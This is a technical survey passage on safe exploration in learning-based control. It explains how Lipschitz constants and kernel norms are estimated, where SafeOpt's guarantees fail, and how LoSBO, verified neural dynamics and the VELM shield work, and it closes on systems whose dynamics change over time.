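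An agent that explores safely measures slopes only inside its safe set, and the steepest slopes often lie outside it. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by $a$ at each step. If the system starts at a distance of 1, its distance after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 when $a$ is 0.9999 and about 22,000 when $a$ is 1.0001. An agent that had tried only values of $a$ up to 0.9999 would have seen the final distance change with $a$ at a slope of at most 4.5, but the average slope between 0.9999 and 1.0001 is about 110 million.

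The simplest remedy is a safety factor. Doubling the observed 0.8 gives 1.6, which is high enough here and reduces the certified radius to 0.75. But the factor is a guess, and 1.6 would be too low if the true constant were 2.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, replace the guess with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima:

1. Draw many random pairs of points and record the largest slope among them.
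2. Repeat this with new pairs to get a collection of largest slopes.
3. Fit a distribution that has an upper limit (a reverse Weibull distribution) to the collection, and check the fit with a statistical test.
4. Take the upper limit and add an allowance that grows with the required confidence.

If the fitted limit is 1.4 with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate is 1.56 at 95 per cent confidence and 1.71 at 99.9 per cent. Moving to the higher confidence level reduces the certified radius in the example from 0.77 to 0.70. The planner needs three such constants, so 95 per cent confidence in each gives only about 86 per cent confidence in all three together. But the guarantee covers all future steps, because a constant that is high enough now will also be high enough at every later step.

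The stated confidence is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. The method also needs deterministic dynamics and independent samples from the whole region, which someone must be able to collect safely. Even then, it can miss a small steep patch. If one pair in a million reveals the patch, a sample of 100,000 pairs will miss it nine times out of ten, and the sampled slopes may still fit the distribution well.

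Knuth and colleagues apply the method to the error of a learned model rather than to the dynamics themselves. The error anywhere in a region is at most

$$\epsilon = L\,b + e$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, $b$ is the largest distance from any point in the region to the training data, and $e$ is the largest error on that data. In their one-dimensional illustration, $L$ is 0.19, $b$ is 0.36 and $e$ is 0.12, so the model is off by at most 0.19. The bound grows with $b$, so the robot has to stay close to its training data or collect more.

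Archived data can sometimes replace new experiments, which avoids the risk of running them. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) estimates the Lipschitz constant from such data and gives conditions under which the estimate is large enough with high probability. However, the data must cover the places where the function is steep.

### Why the kernel norm is hard to know

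Certificates based on Gaussian processes need a bound on how complicated the unknown function is. The usual measure is the *kernel norm*, or in full the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the part of a Gaussian process that describes how closely the values at two points should agree. If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points and $y$ is the list of measurements, the lowest norm of any function that fits the data exactly is

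$$\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}$$

If two neighbouring points have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves, a function that equals 1 at both points can have a norm as low as 1.03. A function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47, because this kernel makes such a sudden change very unlikely.

The formula gives only a lower limit. If every measurement is zero, the formula gives zero, even if the function has a tall spike between two measured points. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls it an open problem to find a reliable upper bound that isn't too cautious, and mentions multiplying the lower limit by a safety factor as a practical substitute. Other recent work, such as *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) and the algorithm of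 Vignola and colleagues, still assumes that the designers know a bound.

The norm matters because it sets the width of the confidence intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a width, in standard deviations, of

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

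where $B$ is the bound on the norm, $R$ is the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The first term covers the complexity of the function and the second covers the noise. A function with a norm of 10 therefore needs intervals at least 10 standard deviations wide on each side. Published experiments have used 2, 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such a shortcut, which invalidates the safety theorem.

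### What happens when the bound is wrong

To test whether the shortcut matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether intervals of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the intervals missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The measurements came from a quarter of the range they checked, so some of these failures may lie far from any measurement.

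They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The next table compares SafeOpt with intervals of two standard deviations, SafeOpt with three assumed values of the norm, and LoSBO, which they propose as a replacement. The score is the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold that the algorithm achieves.

| | Width of 2 | Norm set to 2.5 | Norm set to 10 (true) | Norm set to 20 | LoSBO |
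|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30% | 68% | 0.02% |
| Unsafe runs, average | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final score | 89% | 89% | 82% | 77% | 91% |

With the chosen $\delta$, the theorem limits the chance of failure to 1 per cent for each function separately. For a norm of 2.5, the average failure rate was 0.9 per cent, but on the worst function the algorithm failed at 13 times the permitted rate.

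Using the true norm removed the violations but left the algorithm stuck at its starting point in 30 per cent of runs. Doubling the norm for extra safety raised this to 68 per cent. A designer who does not know the norm therefore cannot just choose a very large number, and cannot tell how large is enough. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. For many kernels, for example, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but does not give a numerical bound. The follow-up *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as it depends on such a bound.

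### Safety without the kernel norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, separates safety from the Gaussian process. After measuring a value $y$ at setting $x$, it adds every setting $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error and $h$ the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a measurement of 1.2, an error of at most 0.1 and $L = 1.5$, it certifies everything within 0.73 units. The Gaussian process only suggests where to measure next, so a bad model can waste experiments but cannot make them unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are high enough and the starting settings are safe, the guarantee holds with certainty.

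Engineers can often relate $L$ and $E$ to familiar quantities, such as a machine's sensitivity to its settings and a sensor's accuracy. But the method needs a known limit on the noise. It also uses only a single measurement to evaluate each new setting, so repeated measurements do not average out the error as they would in a Gaussian process. SafeOpt's guarantee of full exploration is also lost.

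LoSBO's high score is also partly due to how it was tested. Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, which a designer cannot do when the function is unknown. When no failure is acceptable, designers need to know $L$ before they start. Fiedler and colleagues advise against estimating it during the run in such cases, because the measurements for the estimate would themselves have to be safe.

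### Estimating the kernel norm from data

Some researchers have tried to estimate the norm instead of avoiding it. *PACSBO* (2024) was an early attempt to do this within a safe optimisation algorithm. Tokmak and colleagues followed it with a method that also has a safety theorem. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and chooses a value near the highest. With more data, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate tightens.

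In their experiments, the algorithm generated 1,000 functions and could discard the nearly 80 with the highest norms. The theorem then gives 99 per cent confidence that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90 per cent. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. The safety guarantee must also allow for noise, which lowers the guaranteed probability of a run without violations to 89 per cent. This guarantee is much weaker than the 99 per cent in the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, but those tests required the true norm.

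The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. But the designers choose how to generate those functions, including how many kernel bumps each contains and how large the bumps can be. If the true function has a larger norm than any function the generator produces, the estimate can be too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that these choices amount to prior knowledge about the function. Their 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions.

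They also estimate separate norms in small cubes around the measurements, so a steep region doesn't force the agent to be cautious where the function is smooth. With this change, the algorithm stayed safe and improved the reward in six simulated robot tasks with up to eight adjustable settings. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. The new algorithm also tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

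*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm from how the lower limit rises as measurements become denser. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between the lower limit and the true norm shrinks at a predictable rate. For example, suppose the squared lower limit is 64 when the points are 0.4 apart, 91 at 0.2 and 97.75 at 0.1. The second increase, 6.75, is a quarter of the first, 27. If this pattern continues with each halving of the distance, the remaining increases add up to 2.25, so the squared norm is 100 and the norm is 10.

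This method needs noise-free measurements spread evenly over the whole region, and every measurement must be safe to take. These conditions hold when engineers replace a slow control program with a faster approximation, because they can run the slow program on a computer as often as they like. They do not hold for a rover when only its landing site is known to be safe. The theory also excludes the Gaussian kernel, one of the most popular choices. The predictable rate appears only once the points are close enough together, so the method can still miss a spike narrower than the finest spacing.

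### Error bars that are too narrow

A model with the right norm can still be unsafe if its kernel is wrong. A kernel has a *length scale*, roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt broke the constraint in some runs, even though they had set the norm to its value under the correct kernel. Using the wrong family of kernels with the right length scale made little difference. Many practical programs adjust the length scale as data arrive, but the usual safety theorems do not cover this adjustment. A shorter length scale is usually more cautious, but the agent then needs more measurements because each one is informative over a smaller distance. LoSBO avoids the problem but requires a known Lipschitz constant.

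Neural networks have no comparable theorem. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and algorithms use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Far from the data, all the networks may make the same wrong prediction. For example, five networks trained only on data from a car braking from speeds below 5 m/s could all extend the same pattern to 20 m/s, where the brakes overheat and lose force. Their predictions of the braking force would be close to each other but all much too high.

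Designers accept the weaker evidence because ensembles handle larger systems than Gaussian processes do. One remedy is to compare the ensemble's error bars with fresh transitions and widen them until they cover enough of the observed outcomes. This requires extra data and shrinks the safe set. As with the sampling tests, the coverage holds only for states like those in the fresh data, and an exploring agent soon leaves those states.

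### Proving something about a model

A proof about a learned model carries over to the real system only if the designers know how much the two can differ. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers and prove that they are safe for the first $K$ steps. They assume the dynamics are a known neural network. For each step, verification software calculates a region that contains every state the network could reach and checks that this region avoids the unsafe states.

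Training begins with a short horizon and lengthens it, keeping a record of starting states that violate the constraint or come close. If one controller cannot pass the check from every starting state, it is used only for the states where it passes, and another is trained for the rest. In one example, a drone has to get past obstacles within 50 steps. Across two driving tasks and three drone tasks, the verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods. The controllers also had no violations in tests over whole episodes, which lasted far longer than the verified horizons.

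The proof is exact for the network, but the network's prediction errors can build up over many steps, as a simulator's can. If its prediction for a real drone is wrong by 1 millimetre at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent, the drone could be more than a metre from its predicted position after 50 steps. To make the proof apply to the drone, designers would have to widen the region at every step to allow for the network's error. The region would then reach an obstacle sooner, so they could verify fewer steps or fewer starting states. The proof also doesn't cover step $K+1$, unless the drone is by then in a set where it can stay safe.

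Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, account for the model's error in the proof. Their system, VELM, models the dynamics with an ordinary formula instead of a neural network, because software can compute the region of reachable states over many steps from a formula without that region growing too fast. In a cart-pole test, VELM learned that the next position is the current position plus 0.02 times the speed, which is what physics predicts for a time step of 0.02 seconds. The model allows for an error of up to $\epsilon$ around the formula's prediction.

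VELM approximates the learning agent's policy with a simpler controller and adjusts this controller until VELM can prove that every reachable state is safe for the whole task. These states become the safe region. When the agent proposes an action, a shield checks whether every outcome within the error range stays in that region. If not, the simpler controller acts instead.

The weak point is $\epsilon$, which VELM takes from the errors in its data. The largest error seen so far is a lower limit on the largest possible error, just as the largest observed slope is for a Lipschitz constant. Wang and Zhu therefore assume that the real next state falls outside the predicted range with probability less than $\delta_M$ in every state. The system then stays safe for $t$ steps with probability at least

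$$(1-\delta_M)^t$$

With $\delta_M = 0.001$, this is only 82 per cent for a 200-step task. To guarantee 99 per cent, $\delta_M$ must be about 1 in 20,000. By the formula from the section on sampled transitions, confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 60,000 fresh random transitions with no misses. Even then, the test would establish the limit only on average over states, but the theorem requires it to hold in each state.

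VELM also starts without an initial safe set. Its first policy is a random neural network that acts without a shield because there is no model yet. After the first round, VELM had almost no violations in ten simulated tasks. It took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that uses a neural model and looks about five steps ahead. On the pole and cart, VELM's shield replaced 12 per cent of actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE's. VELM usually got about as much reward as an algorithm with no safety restriction. These results suggest that the learned formulas were accurate for the simulators, whose dynamics are mostly formulas of the same kind. The dynamics of a real machine with loose joints or sticky bearings may not fit such a formula.

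### When the system changes

Most guarantees in this field assume that the dynamics stay the same, but brakes wear out, batteries weaken and robots pick up loads. Many algorithms handle these changes badly because they never discard old data. They keep only the models that fit both the old data and the new, which is right if the system is fixed.

Suppose early tests show that a car's braking rate is between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². Months later the brakes have worn, the true rate is 4.7, and new tests put it between 4.5 and 4.9. An algorithm that keeps only the rates within both ranges concludes that the rate is between 4.8 and 4.9. This estimate is more precise than either test's, but it excludes the true rate. The algorithm would certify a speed of 9.8 m/s at 10 metres from a wall, but the car now needs 10.2 metres to stop from that speed. A larger change would be easier to notice. If the new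 range were 4.3 to 4.7, the two ranges would not overlap, which would show that something had changed.

If designers know how fast the brakes can wear, the certificate can account for it. Suppose the braking rate can fall by at most 0.1 m/s² each month. A lower limit of 4.8 m/s² then becomes 4.2 m/s² after six months, and the certified speed at 10 metres drops from 9.8 to 9.2 m/s until a new brake test raises it. The safe set therefore shrinks between tests, and keeping it large requires testing more often.

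A monitor can detect changes that nobody predicted. VELM checks whether each new transition lies within the range its model allows and learns a new model if one does not. Wang and Zhu use this check mainly to avoid unnecessary computation, but it would also react to a sudden change in the dynamics. However, it would react only after the first unexpected transition, which may already have taken the system to a state it cannot recover from. VELM also keeps its old data, so after a change its formula would have to fit data from two different systems, and the allowed error would grow to cover both. Discarding the old data would avoid this, but the agent would have to start again with very little data.

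In both cases the agent needs somewhere safe to collect new data. A small initial safe set with a wide margin can provide this long after the larger set has become unreliable. For example, a brake test that starts 10 metres from the wall at 5 m/s is safe as long as the braking rate is at least 1.25 m/s², a quarter of its original value.
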